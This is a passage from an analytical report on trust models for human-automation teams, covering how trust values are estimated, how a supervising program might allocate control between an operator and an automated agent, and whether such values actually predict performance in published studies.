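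Van Maanen and his co-authors also looked for relative trust directly in the participants' choices. They compared pairs of periods in which one party performed the same but a rival performed differently, and checked whether people chose the first party equally often in both. For periods of six trials, the frequencies differed in 68% of the participants' records. This is weak evidence of relative trust, because any difference counted and two short series of choices will often differ by chance.

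### Inferring trust without asking

Asking for a trust rating after every trial is practical in a laboratory but would soon annoy an operator at work. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which suggested that trust could be inferred from monitoring instead. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* reports that Lu and Sarter proposed inferring trust from eye movements, such as how long a person's gaze rests on one place.

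The same paper describes an online model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek that treats trust as a hidden variable, one the program does not observe directly. The program estimates trust from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour using a dynamic Bayesian network (a set of probabilities linking what happens at one moment to what happens at the next).

A simplified example shows how an intervention can reveal trust. Suppose a program starts with a 70% probability that a supervisor's trust in a robot is high. A supervisor with high trust takes over on 10% of occasions, and one with low trust on 60%. If the supervisor takes over, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of high trust to

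0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28

The program infers trust from the supervisor's interventions, so its estimate will be misleading if the supervisor took over for another reason, such as boredom or a wish to practise. Even if the program correctly predicts the next intervention, it may not have measured the supervisor's trust.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the main alternative, a weighted Beta model that predicted people's trust ratings more accurately than existing models.

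### Predicting an average person

Dekarske and colleagues tested how much a person's earlier trust adds to a prediction. Eighty people searched a grid for odd-looking circles alongside an automated searcher, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of those it had found. The searcher's capability changed from trial to trial for one group and only between blocks of 21 trials for the other. Participants rated their trust after each of 63 trials, and the researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1.

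The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) of each model's predictions.

| Model | Capability changed between trials | Capability constant within blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on current capability only | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Time series, fitted to the same group | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| Time series, fitted to the other group | 0.094 | 0.067 |

Adding the history of trust reduced the error by 31% in one group and 23% in the other. Most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers applied one group's model to the other, and in the second group the borrowed model did worse than the plain regression. The fitted models may reflect the timing of each experiment's schedule as much as any general habit of trust.

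These errors are also much smaller than a supervisor could expect with a single operator. The regression's published standard errors imply that its predictions typically missed individual ratings by about 0.3, so errors below 0.1 must refer to each group's average rating. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, and a program working with one person needs to account for those differences.

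### People who gain and lose trust differently

One way to handle these differences is to group people by how their trust changes. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people do a surveillance task with an automated threat detector that was right between 62% and 70% of the time. In each of 100 trials, participants could accept the detector's result or check the images themselves, which took time away from a second task. They rated their trust after each trial.

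The researchers fitted a Beta model for each participant, with personal starting values and separate weights for the detector's successes and failures. They then divided the participants into three types.

| Type | People | Average model error | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Trials on which they followed the detector without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.057 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 42% |
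| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.064 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.243 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 40% |

For the average disbeliever, one failure counted as much as 15 successes. With the average parameter values for each type, a detector that succeeded 66 times and failed 34 times would leave a Bayesian decision maker with a trust value of 0.66 and a disbeliever with 0.15.

Disbelievers checked the images on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. Despite the extra checking, they were not significantly better at detecting threats. They also did worse on the second task, and their total scores were about 11% lower.

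The error of 0.057 is low partly because the model updated its parameters for each person after every trial, using that person's latest rating. A program that could not keep asking for ratings would probably be less accurate. The error for oscillators is four times as large, partly because the researchers used each person's model error as one of the two measures for forming the groups, so this group is largely made up of people whose trust the model predicted poorly. Oscillators still followed the detector without checking about as often as the Bayesian decision makers did, so a person's reliance can be ordinary even when their ratings are erratic.

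Knowing a person's type before they start work would be useful. Chung and Yang tried to predict it from seven characteristics, including neuroticism, extraversion and expectations of automation. Their decision tree was right 70% of the time for people outside its training data. But 91 of the 130 participants, also 70%, were Bayesian decision makers, so always guessing that type would have done about as well overall. Unlike that guess, the tree did identify some disbelievers and oscillators.

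The types depend partly on what researchers measure. Chung and Yang describe one earlier study that divided people into followers and preservers based on their behaviour, and another that divided them into confident and sceptical groups. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly after failures and regained more afterwards.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, published by Daniel Williams and colleagues in October 2025, presents a model that lets trust fall and rise at different rates. In the study, 51 people supervised a simulated search for survivors and reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The model calculates the next trust value from the current one and the latest performance. It uses one linear equation when the search is going worse than usual and another, with different constants, when it is going at least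 as well as usual. Adding an earlier trust value made little difference to the predictions.

Williams and colleagues classed about 59% of the participants as ambivalent, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic. Pessimists lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and optimists did the reverse. Even in the ambivalent group, a given shortfall in performance lowered trust 2.7 times as much as an equal improvement raised it.

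The pessimists' equations are harder to interpret. Both multiply performance by a negative constant, so during a good spell, a further improvement in performance lowers predicted trust. It seems more likely that the equations also reflect something else, such as a slow drift in trust over the session, than that some people become suspicious of sudden success.

The researchers fitted the models to each person's first full session, tested them on the second, and compared each model's largest error for any participant. The single model for everybody had the largest error, followed by the individual models and then the models for pessimists and optimists. Williams and colleagues say the individual models did worse than the group models because they fitted quirks of the first session too closely. That may be right, but the comparison also favours small groups. The optimistic group had only about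 four members, and the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51. A fairer test would compare the group model and the individual model on the same person.

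## From two trust values to a decision on control

A supervisor with one trust value for the operator and another for the automated agent still needs a rule for deciding which one takes control. The simplest rule is to give control to whichever has the higher value. If the values equal the true success rates and every mistake does the same harm, no other rule based on those two numbers will get more trials right.

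Estimated values are a weaker guide, especially after only a few trials. In the four-action example from van Maanen's thesis, the operator performs 1, 3, 2, 4 instead of the correct 1, 2, 3, 4, and the machine performs 2, 2, 3, 4. After two trials, each has been right once, so both have a trust value of 1/2. If the operator has been in control so far, the team will get two of the four actions right if the supervisor breaks the tie in the operator's favour, and three if it favours the machine.

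### Requiring a lead

After all four trials, the operator's trust value is 1/2 and the machine's is 3/4. Van Maanen and van Dongen subtract the operator's value from the machine's to get a preference of 1/4 for the machine, which counts only if it exceeds a threshold. The machine gets the task if the threshold is 0.2, but the preference is too small if the threshold is 0.3. The model does not specify who should do the task in that case, but the natural choice is to leave control where it is.

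They expected the right threshold to depend on how uncertain the trust values are and how urgent and important the decision is, but they called the theory on this immature. The uncertainty, at least, is easy to calculate. With four trials each, the lead of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.33, so luck could easily explain it. With 100 trials each and the same success rates, the standard error would be 0.07. A supervisor that required a lead of two standard errors would need a lead of 0.66 with four trials each and 0.13 with 100.

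A threshold can also leave the worse party in control. If the threshold stays at 0.2 and the agent is better by slightly less than that, the team could keep losing almost one success in every five trials. Van Maanen and van Dongen predicted that higher thresholds would lead people to make more wrong choices for this reason.

### Blending two outputs

When the outputs are quantities, such as steering angles or speeds, the supervisor can combine them instead of choosing one. Suppose the operator steers 10 degrees left with a trust value of 0.6, and the agent steers 4 degrees left with a trust value of 0.8. Weighting each angle by its trust value gives

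(0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 4) / (0.6 + 0.8) = 6.6 degrees

*A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems* (2017) applies this idea to robots that people drive remotely. A computed value for the operator's trust in the robot sets the balance between manual and autonomous commands. A second value, for the robot's trust in the operator, adjusts the forces the operator feels through the controls, which changes how hard the operator has to work. In an experiment with 30 people, task performance was 12.8% higher and workload 10.7% lower than when operators set the level of autonomy themselves. Some of that improvement may have come from the adjusted forces rather than from the way manual and autonomous commands were combined.

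*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) compares a blending method with all-or-nothing switching. In a navigation experiment with 20 people, blending reduced workload by 14.3% and improved usability by 9.9%. Both figures describe the experience of operating the robot. A supervisor would also want to know how often it reached its goal.

Blending can produce a worse result than either party's own output. If the operator steers left around a tree and the agent steers right, the weighted average may go straight into the tree. Success rates are also poor weights for averaging numerical outputs. If both parties' errors are independent and centred on zero, the most accurate average weights each output by the inverse of its error variance. An agent that is typically off by 2 degrees would get four times the weight of an operator who is typically off by 4. A record of successes and failures does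 not include error sizes, so the supervisor would have to log them separately.

Changing the weights during the work can also destabilise a robot that sends forces back to its operator. In *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*, Yue Wang (2017) identifies the trust-based scaling of commands and forces as a possible source of instability and proposes keeping the system passive, so that it never gives out more energy than it takes in.

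### Counting benefits and costs

The rules so far ignore what is at stake. A supervisor can instead estimate the net benefit of giving each party control:

net benefit = n × [T × V − (1 − T) × C] − S

Here T is the party's trust value, V is the value of a success, C is the loss from an error, and n is the number of trials for which the party would stay in control. S is the loss from a handover, such as the time it takes to brief the new party. The supervisor applies S only to the party that is not already in control.

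Suppose the operator is in control with two trials left, and the trust values are those from the earlier example, 0.50 for the operator and 0.75 for the agent. A success adds 10 to the net benefit, an error subtracts 10 and a handover subtracts 12. Keeping the operator has a net benefit of 2 × (5 − 5) = 0. Switching to the agent has a net benefit of 2 × (7.5 − 2.5) − 12 = −2. The supervisor should therefore keep the operator, although a threshold rule set at 0.2 would hand control to the agent.

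The rules can also disagree in the other direction. If the agent's value is only 0.60 but ten trials remain, switching has a net benefit of 10 × (6 − 4) − 12 = 8. The supervisor should switch, but the threshold rule would keep the operator in control because the agent's lead is only 0.10.

When both parties' errors cost the same, switching pays if

agent's value − operator's value > S / (n × (V + C))

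This is still a threshold, but it now depends on the stakes and the time left. With the figures above, it is 0.30 for two trials, 0.20 for three and 0.06 for ten. The calculation assumes that both success rates stay the same for all n trials, so n should be small if the operator is likely to tire or recover soon.

If the parties make different kinds of errors, the party with the lower trust value may be the better choice even when handovers carry no penalty. Suppose the agent's errors are mostly needless attacks, with a penalty of 60 each, while the operator's are mostly missed targets, with a penalty of 10 each. Each trial is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 60 = −7.5 with the agent in control and 0 with the operator. A trust value that counts all errors equally does not reflect this difference, so the supervisor needs a separate count for each kind of error.

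Van Maanen and van Dongen recognised that the cost of switching tasks could reverse the choice implied by two trust values, but they left it out of their formula. The profit formula from Ali and colleagues includes the cost of using each party but not the cost of switching between them.

### Choosing who chooses

Van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen describe three levels of support that a supervising program can give an operator. At the lowest level, the program shows how well each party has done, and the operator chooses which to rely on. At the next level, the program recommends or makes the choice, perhaps subject to the operator's veto. At the highest, which they call meta-reliance, the program also tracks whether it or the operator has been better at making this choice.

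Meta-reliance takes four Beta estimates. In the guessing game, two of them track how often the operator and the decision aid predict the right number. The other two track how often each picks a prediction that turns out to be right. Each trial has five steps:

1. The operator and the aid each predict a number.
2. The operator chooses whose prediction to follow.
3. The aid makes its own choice, following whichever party has the higher trust value for predicting.
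4. If these choices differ, the aid adopts the choice made by whichever party has the higher trust value for choosing.
5. The correct number appears, and the aid updates all four estimates.

Suppose the trust values for predicting are 0.60 for the operator and 0.70 for the aid, and those for choosing are 0.74 and 0.70. The operator predicts 3, the aid predicts 1, and the operator chooses 3. The aid would choose 1 based on the prediction records alone. The final answer is 3 because the operator has the better record of choosing.

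This can be sensible because the operator may know something about the trial that isn't in the record, such as that they have just lost track of the sequence. If the two parties' errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of trials, so choosing perfectly between them would give 88% accuracy, compared with 70% from always following the aid.

However, it is hard to identify good choosers because most trials do not show which chooser is better. With the same success rates and unrelated errors, exactly one prediction would be right on 46% of trials. If the operator and the aid made different choices on half of those, one chooser would be right and the other wrong on only 23 of every 100 trials. In van Maanen's test, meta-reliance did no better than the aid's own choices.

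### Yes-or-no questions

A supervisor may also have more than two opinions to combine, as in the drone experiment, where each participant had a colleague as well as a classifier. Klos and La Poutré (2006), in *A versatile approach to combining trust values for making binary decisions*, study a program that must answer a yes-or-no question from the reports of several observers. It keeps a Beta trust value for each observer and learns the correct answer after every round. They propose four methods:

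- Majority: give the answer that most observers reported, ignoring trust.
- Average: give the answer whose supporters have the higher average trust value.
- Evidence: add up the successes and failures of each answer's supporters, calculate one Beta mean for each group, and give the answer with the higher mean.
- Likelihood: give the answer that makes the whole set of reports more probable.

In the likelihood method, the program first assumes that the answer is yes and multiplies the trust values of everyone who reported yes by one minus the trust value of each one who reported no. It then assumes that the answer is no, repeats the calculation with the two groups swapped, and compares the results.

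Suppose a classifier with a trust value of 0.65 outputs yes on whether to attack, while the operator and a colleague, each with a trust value of 0.60, answer no. The average method gives yes because the classifier has the higher trust value, but the majority method gives no because two of the three answers are no. The likelihood of yes is 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.104, and the likelihood of no is 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.126, so the answer is no. If the classifier's trust value rose to 0.75, the likelihoods would be 0.120 and 0.090, and the answer would be yes.

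The likelihood method is weighted voting in which each vote has a weight of ln(T/(1 − T)). A trust value of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, and a value of 0.6 gives 0.41. One observer at 0.9 therefore correctly outvotes two at 0.6. If the trust values themselves were the weights, the two observers would win by 1.2 to 0.9. An observer at 0.5 has no influence. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the program treats the observer's yes as evidence for no.

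This gave the likelihood method an advantage in Klos and La Poutré's simulations, which used seven observers and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. When each observer was right 40% of the time, the majority was usually wrong, and the likelihood method learned to answer the opposite. By simple probability, the majority of seven such observers is right 29% of the time, so the opposite answer is right 71% of the time. The evidence method did only slightly better than chance, because it ignores how many observers are in each group. It matched the likelihood method when one observer was much better than the rest. When the observers were very reliable, simple majority voting did slightly better than either method.

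With only an operator and an agent, the likelihood method adds little. If they disagree, it follows whichever has the higher trust value. If they agree, it accepts their answer unless their trust values add up to less than 1.

The method also assumes that observers make mistakes independently, but operators and classifiers looking at the same footage may not. In the example with the classifier at 0.65, suppose the colleague copies the operator, so that their two reports contain only one opinion. The likelihoods become 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 for yes and 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 for no, and the correct choice changes from no to yes. Trust values based on each observer's separate record cannot reveal the copying, so the program would also have to track how often the two make the same mistakes.

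### Trust in both directions

Some designs also use the operator's trust in the machine or the machine's trust in the operator. *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015) builds on the comparison between trust and self-confidence that Lee and Moray studied. Its program bases both values on objective measures of the human and the robot at work and uses them to allocate manual and autonomous control.

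Their experiments tested whether this scheme captures how people allocate control. Success on that test supports the scheme as a model of people's beliefs, but not as a guide to who should have control. Saeidi and Wang also developed an algorithm that gradually moves the operator towards a better pattern of allocation. It uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. They demonstrated the algorithm only in simulation.

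A robot can also compare its trust in the human with its confidence in itself. *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes* (Roehr and Shi) outlines a robot that uses its self-confidence to change its own level of autonomy. *Robot Trust and Self-Confidence Role Arbitration Method for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (Qiao Wang, 2024) uses both values to decide whether the person or the robot leads when they work in physical contact.

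High trust in a robot's driving can lead a system to give the human more control over planning. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) describes a robot that can take a safe route around a pair of obstacles or a more efficient, narrow route between them. If the operator trusts the robot to follow the narrow route and is not overloaded, the system switches to manual planning so that the operator can choose it. When trust is low, the robot plans the safe route itself.

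Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, also give the operator control when trust is high, but to guard against over-trust. One operator looks after several agents and can work with only one at a time. The operator takes manual control of an agent when the operator's trust in it rises above an upper limit, and lets it work alone when that trust falls below a lower limit. The agent's trust in the operator also has limits, but the operator lets the agent work alone when this trust is too high and takes manual control when it is too low.

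Each agent requests the operator's attention once per period. When several agents are waiting, the operator attends to the one whose trust values are closest to a limit that requires manual control. The program lengthens or shortens an agent's turn as its trust values approach their limits, and the schedule works only if every agent gets its full turn before its next request. In the simulation, three agents had periods of ten seconds and initial turns of two, three and four seconds. That left one second unused, so the schedule would fail if all three turns grew by a second.

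The test was a computer simulation without people, and it provides little evidence about trust. With the constants in the paper, better performance by an agent lowers the operator's trust in it. The simulation also draws fault rates from a distribution in which half the values are negative. It can still show that the scheduling method works when trust follows the given equations.

### A party without control produces no record

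In the guessing game and in Klos and La Poutré's simulations, every party answers on every trial. When only the party in control produces outcomes, the other party's trust value can change only through forgetting, so a low value may become permanent.

Suppose an operator has a long record and a trust value of 0.60, which is also the operator's true success rate. A new agent with a true success rate of 0.80 gets five trials. There is a 26% chance that it succeeds on three or fewer, which would make its Beta mean 0.57 at most. A supervisor that follows the higher value will then return control to the operator and may never try the agent again. As long as the operator keeps control, the team will average one fewer success in every five trials because of a few unlucky outcomes.

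If the supervisor instead overrates an agent, the mistake corrects itself because the agent gets control, makes errors and loses trust. A wrong rating therefore tends to last only when it is too low.

Cautious trust values increase the danger. With the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, even five successes in five trials would give the new agent a value of only 0.57. With the upper end, three successes in five would give 0.88, so the agent would keep control until it had a longer record. Using the upper end is a reasonable way to learn about a new agent when mistakes do little harm, but a bad way to choose who decides on an attack.

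Shadow running avoids the problem by having the idle party give an answer that is not acted on. The supervisor scores that answer once the outcome is known. This adds little work when the idle party is a classifier. An idle operator, however, must do all the work that the agent was supposed to take over, and people may also try less hard when their answers have no effect.

Shadow running works better for separate judgements than for continuous control. An idle autopilot can calculate a steering command, but the aircraft follows the pilot's command, so the supervisor can't see where the autopilot's would have led and can only check whether the two agree. If the pilot is steering badly, a good autopilot will disagree often and lose trust as a result.

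Another remedy is to give the idle party control occasionally. If it gets 5% of the trials and its success rate is 0.20 lower, the team loses an average of only one success per 100 trials. But evidence builds up slowly. Even if the supervisor knew that the operator's success rate was 0.60, it would need about 40 trials of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent was better when the agent's true rate was 0.80. If the agent got 5% of the trials, collecting those 40 would take about 800 trials in total.

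If the supervisor runs these trials on low-stakes cases to limit the harm, it should compare the agent's results with the operator's on similar cases, because low-stakes cases may be easier than the rest.

### Rapid switching

If both parties do produce a record on every trial, their trust values may cross repeatedly. Suppose the operator succeeds only on odd-numbered trials and the agent only on even-numbered ones. Under the exponential rule with a discount factor of 0.8, each party's value settles at 0.56 after a success and 0.44 after a failure. A supervisor that follows the higher value will switch after every trial, always to the party that is about to fail. The team will then fail on every trial, although either party alone would succeed on half of them.

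Real records are rarely so regular, but chance alone can cause frequent switching. If two parties each have a constant success rate of 0.6 and their outcomes are independent, their trust values cross about once every six trials with a discount factor of 0.8. Raising the factor to 0.95 reduces this to about once every 11 trials, but the values then respond more slowly to real changes. None of these switches improves the success rate, and each one adds the burden of a handover.

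Many of these switches can be prevented if the party in control keeps control until the other's trust value is higher by a set threshold. In the alternating example, the lead never exceeds 0.12, so a threshold of 0.15 would stop the switching. For the two random records with a discount factor of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.23, so chance alone would still produce a lead above that threshold fairly often.

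People seem to apply something like an uneven threshold. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators could switch between fully autonomous and robot-assisted navigation. Once the robot's reliability had improved, the operators waited longer to return to autonomy than they had waited to leave it. A supervisor could be designed to do the same by requiring a larger lead in trust to give the agent control than to take it away. This would make sense if the agent's errors were more serious, but it would also leave the agent underused for longer after a repair.

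A minimum holding time directly limits how often control can switch. If each party must keep control for at least ten trials, control can switch at most once every ten trials, however much the trust values fluctuate. The expected loss from holding to a wrong choice is also limited while the success rates stay the same. If those rates differ by 0.2, ten trials under the worse party produce two fewer successes on average.

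A holding time needs an exception for emergencies, since a supervisor should not wait ten trials to replace an operator who has collapsed or an agent whose camera has failed. The exception should depend on direct evidence of the fault, such as a lost video signal. If a sharp fall in the trust value could trigger it, a few chance failures could cause rapid switching again.

Physical systems may need safeguards even when switches are infrequent. In Yue Wang's design for remotely operating a team of robots, the robot with the highest trust value becomes the leader, and the operator feels forces that depend on the leader's position relative to its neighbours. Changing the leader can therefore change those forces abruptly. The design uses the same passivity requirement as before to keep the system stable, but stability does not ensure that the new leader is the better choice.

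## Do trust values predict performance?

Every rule for allocating control by trust is based on the assumption that the party with the higher trust value is more likely to succeed on the next trial. To test this without using the values to allocate control, researchers need only a log of outcomes and the trust values calculated before each one.

### What a fair test needs

The program must compute each trust value before the outcome it predicts, using only earlier outcomes. Settings such as the discount factor should come from other sessions, because a factor tuned to one record will appear to predict that record well. The log should include predictions and outcomes for both the operator and the agent, preferably on the same trials. If it covers only the party in control, nobody can check the other party's trust value.

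Trust values can be scored on discrimination as well as calibration. They discriminate if they are higher before successes than before failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 trials, and three programs predict its performance. Program A gives a trust value of 0.7 every time. Program B gives 0.9 before 50 of the trials, 45 of which are successes, and 0.5 before the other 50, 25 of which are successes. Program C gives 0.4 where B gives 0.9, and 0 where B gives 0.5.

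| Program | Trust values | Brier score | Chance that a success had a higher value than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.4 and 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the trust value and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher trust value than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Program A is perfectly calibrated, but its values don't help predict which trials will fail. Program C separates successes from failures as well as B does, but a supervisor comparing its values with an operator's well-calibrated 0.6 would never use the agent.

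Checking calibration takes a lot of data. If a party has a trust value of 0.8 before each of 100 trials and then succeeds on 74 of them, the shortfall from the expected 80 is only 1.5 standard errors.

The predictions also have to be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as the party's long-run average. A trust value that gives more weight to recent trials can easily be less accurate than that average. For an agent with a constant success rate of 0.7, always predicting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.210. The exponential rule with a discount factor of 0.8 gives a worse score of 0.233, because its estimate shifts after chance runs of successes or failures.

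Even real changes in accuracy may be too small for tracking them to improve predictions. If the drone classifier spent equal time at each of its four accuracy settings, its average accuracy was 75%. Always predicting 0.75 would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and knowing the exact setting at every moment would improve it only to 0.1825. With a discount factor of 0.8, noise alone would add 0.020 to the score, four times the possible gain of 0.005.

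A supervisor choosing between two parties also needs to know how often the party with the higher trust value is the one that turns out to be right. Only trials where exactly one party is right can show this. The baseline on those trials is to follow the same party every time.

### The 2007 replay study

Van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen ran a test of this last kind in 2007. Forty-three Dutch university students played two sessions of the guessing game, each with 101 trials and a decision aid that was right about 70% of the time. They could not write anything down, and a cover story encouraged them to look for complex patterns that did not exist.

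The researchers ran their trust model on the 86 recorded sessions afterwards, so its choices could not affect the students' choices. The model kept a Beta estimate of each party's accuracy, with a discount factor whose value the researchers did not report. Whenever the two predictions differed, the model used the prediction of the party with the higher trust value.

Exactly one party was right on 47.6% of trials, or about 48 per session. On those trials, the students chose the correct prediction 58.7% of the time and the model did so 66.4% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

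Meta-reliance, in which the program also tracks who makes better choices, did not significantly improve on the model's choices. On 22% of trials, either the student's choice or the model's choice was correct, but not both. On those trials, the model's choice was correct 59.2% of the time and meta-reliance 59.8% (p = 0.81), a gain of about one correct answer every seven sessions.

### Always following the aid

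When exactly one party was right, it was the aid 65.8% of the time, so a supervisor that always followed the aid would have scored almost as high as the model, which scored 66.4%. Van Maanen and his co-authors do not make this comparison. This report calculated it, and the other figures in the table that they did not report, from their published averages.

| Rule | Correct when exactly one party was right | Correct on all trials |
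|---|---|---|
| Always follow the operator | 34.2% | 54.9% |
| Students' own choices | 58.7% | 66.6% |
| Always follow the aid | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| Trust model | 66.4% | 70.3% |
| Follow whichever party did better in that session | about 67% | about 70.6% |
| Perfect choice on every trial | 100% | 86.3% |

The last column assumes the aid was right on exactly 70% of trials. The figures for following the better party in each session assume the sessions' results followed a bell curve. That rule can only be applied in hindsight, but it means following the same party for the whole session.

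The model's advantage over always following the aid is about one correct answer every four sessions. This advantage could have come entirely from the roughly one session in ten in which the operator did better than the aid. Recognising those sessions is useful, but it does not require predicting when the better performer will change.

Van Maanen et al. argue that relying only on the aid could not be optimal, because the operator was right in 34.2% of the trials where only one of the two was right. Choosing perfectly between them could have gained all 34.2 percentage points over relying on the aid alone, but the trust model gained 0.6.

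The experimenters intended the two parties to be about equally accurate, but the published averages imply that the aid was right about 15 percentage points more often. A gap that large makes it hard to outperform a rule that never updates.

The model started with equal trust in both parties and had to identify the better one, as a supervisor must with an unfamiliar agent. It still did no worse than a rule in which the better party was specified from the start. Counting successes would probably have been enough to identify the better party, though. With the average success rates, the aid would have had more successes than the operator after 20 trials in roughly four sessions out of five, and after 50 trials in more than nine out of ten.

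The unreported discount factor affects how often the model chooses correctly. If both success rates stayed constant and trials were independent, a factor of 0.8 would make the model switch to the operator too readily and choose correctly only about 58% of the time, compared with about 65% for a factor of 0.98. The model's actual score suggests that it either discounted old trials slowly or detected some real differences between sessions. If the researchers chose the factor after seeing how well it worked on these records, even the model's small advantage over the aid could be an artefact.

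The study provides good evidence that people chose worse than a simple rule would have, but very little evidence that updating trust after every trial improves prediction. It also does not test calibration, since adding 0.2 to both trust values would not have changed any choices.

### Estimating a person's chance of being right

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested predictions for individual cases. Participants used people's age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours to judge whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. A statistical model answered the same question and gave a confidence level for each answer.

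Thirty participants first judged 20 cases. A program turned their answers into a set of if-then rules, which the participants could correct. To estimate a participant's chance of being right on a new case, the program found ten similar cases with known answers and checked how often the participant's rules answered them correctly. It moved the result towards 50% when the cases were less similar. For example, if the rules were right on eight of the ten cases, but the cases were only similar enough to give that result half weight, the estimate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

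The participants then judged 20 more cases without help. Their average estimates correlated with their actual accuracy at r = 0.48, though with only 30 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.72. When exactly one party was right, comparing the person's estimate with the AI's confidence picked the correct party 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that used only the AI's confidence.

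This is better evidence than the replay study that trust values predict performance, because the two parties were more evenly matched. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 later cases, and people in a pilot study were also right about 70% of the time. If the participants did equally well, always following the AI would have been correct on only about half of the cases where exactly one party was right. Adding the person's estimate still helped only modestly. If the two parties' errors were independent, each participant had about eight cases where only one party was right, and adding the estimate got less than one more of them right.

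A more revealing baseline would be each participant's score on the first 20 cases. If participants' true success rates had a standard deviation of 0.10, their early scores would have a correlation of about 0.49 with their later accuracy, much the same as the elaborate method achieved. The standard deviation is assumed, but the example shows why a positive correlation does not prove that the rules were needed.

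The experimenters also selected cases on which the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. In ordinary use, a supervisor would first have to establish that they match. It could not simply rely on people's stated confidence instead, because a small study by the same researchers found no statistically significant relationship between that confidence and people's accuracy.

### A larger test with a modern AI model

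In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, on questions that tested general knowledge, scientific reasoning, understanding of long documents and the ability to spot deception. They used 40% of the items to learn how stated confidence related to accuracy and to set the rules for choosing between human and AI, then reported results on the remaining 952.

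The AI was right on 68.9% of these items and the majority of the human raters on 49.9%. Choosing between them by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four items. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, which would be about 85 of the 952, so the method achieved very little of the possible improvement. Xu and colleagues explain that the AI's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers. Low AI confidence was also a poor reason to prefer a person, because even on the items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working without help.

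These confidence ratings are not trust values built up from experience, but they can be tested in the same way, and they reflect information about each question that a running score would lack. The AI's calibrated confidence had a Brier score of 0.174, compared with 0.214 for always predicting its overall accuracy of 68.9% and about 0.179 for predicting its average accuracy on each of the eight sources of questions. The comparison with the source averages is rough, because those averages come from the test results themselves and the 0.174 may cover a slightly different selection of items. Still, it suggests that most of the predictive value came from knowing what kind of question the AI was answering. A separate long-run average for each kind of task might have predicted performance almost as well.

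### Predicting help for a remote robot

In remote operation, the human and the machine often do different jobs, so a supervisor cannot simply compare their success rates. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot exploring tunnels while a remote operator stood by to suggest a route. The program in the study predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make alone and how much progress will follow if the operator steps in.

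The researchers trained the program on 134 simulated missions. They measured progress by the growth in the area explored and excluded from the robot's record any periods when it was following an operator's directions. Otherwise, a skilled operator would have made the robot look more capable than it was.

A small prediction error would not by itself show that these predictions are useful. If most scores are within about 0.1 of their average, always predicting the average will also give small errors. In a simpler version of the program, the robot asks for help when its predicted progress is below 0.2 alone and above 0.2 with help. Since the researchers chose those thresholds by testing alternatives, many scores may have been close together near the bottom of the scale.

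Predicting progress after an intervention also differs from predicting the intervention's benefit. Suppose a robot pauses at a junction and would find the way by itself in five seconds. If the operator steps in after four, the progress that follows will count in the operator's favour. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to withhold help at random on some comparable occasions, which is acceptable when the robot is merely slow but not when it is about to fall.

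### Checks that do not test prediction

Much of the other research that gives trust values to both people and machines checks those values against something other than later performance. Vinanzi and colleagues required an experiment for each of the 101 robotics models in their review, but the experiment did not have to test the trust values against later performance. A model could qualify if its trust values matched people's ratings or if a robot using those values behaved sensibly.

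*Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, a study of car-part assembly, uses performance and faults to calculate a person's trust in a robot and the robot's trust in the person. In its first experiment, 32 people each handed a screwdriver to a robot three times. When they rated their trust in the robot as high, the calculated value was also high. The paper presents this as proof that the trust model is effective, but the result only supports using the formula as a belief model. The robot then calculates its trust in the person with a similar formula and moves more slowly when that trust is low. A test of prediction would check whether people with low trust values later fumbled more handovers.

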